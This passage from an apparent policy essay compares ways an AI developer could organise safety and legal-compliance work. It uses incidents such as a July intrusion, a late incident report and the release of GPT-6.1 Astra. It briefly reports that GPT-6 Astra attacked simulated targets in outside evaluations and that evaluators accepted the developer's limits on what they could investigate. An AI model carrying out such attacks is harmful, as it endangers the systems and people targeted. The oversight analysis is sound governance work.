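She would also have needed their help to write the report. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the report must explain why the incident qualifies. That depends on how much the model's behaviour increased the risk. Someone also had to decide whether customers should keep using the model during the repair, which the reporting deadline does not settle. Even a plain breach of a legal duty therefore involves both kinds of work.

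Outsiders might never notice a breach like this. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

### Three designs compared

A developer could separate the two functions, combine them under one head, or combine them and add outside evaluators. The table lists what each design would have needed to act in the three cases.

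| Case | Two separate functions | One combined function | Combined function with outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| July intrusion | A shared record of warnings, and power for either head to stop a test | Enough staff to follow up the breach in May, and power to stop a test | The same, and access for evaluators to internal tests while they run |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A head of risk who can block a release or appeal to the board | A head who can do the same | Time for evaluators to run their own tests, and a route to the board |
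| Late report | Safety staff who tell compliance on the first day | One person assigned to watch the deadline | Nothing more from the evaluators |

The combined function handles the late report best, and might have done better in July, because fewer warnings have to cross between departments. But legal work can take up too much of its staff's time. Suppose it has 20 people, and 12 of them work on duties imposed by one state. If two more states pass similar laws and each requires another three people, only two are left to look for dangers that no law mentions. The head can reserve eight people for that work, but will be under pressure to lend them out whenever a deadline approaches.

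Separating the two functions protects those eight people better, because their head has no filings to make. But the company then has to make sure the two groups share what they know. In July, OpenAI had trouble passing warnings between its existing teams, so another boundary could have made things worse.

Outside evaluators help most with the objections about expertise and pay, because they can compare several companies' models and don't need to own shares in any of them. But they have less power than they seem to. The UK institute could report how often GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets, but could not decide whether OpenAI would release it. METR and Redwood accepted OpenAI's limits on what they could investigate. Evaluators would need to choose their own questions and report to the board or a regulator as well as to the managers who hired them.

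All three designs would have failed in July if nobody with the authority to stop the test had understood the warnings. That authority probably matters more than the choice between one function and two. For a developer with few legal duties, a combined function with outside evaluators looks like the best of the three, as long as its head doesn't also build the models and can take concerns to the board. It wastes less scarce expertise, and the evaluators can look for what the company has missed. The case for a second function gets stronger as legislators add duties, because each new filing deadline takes people away from hazards that no rule covers yet.
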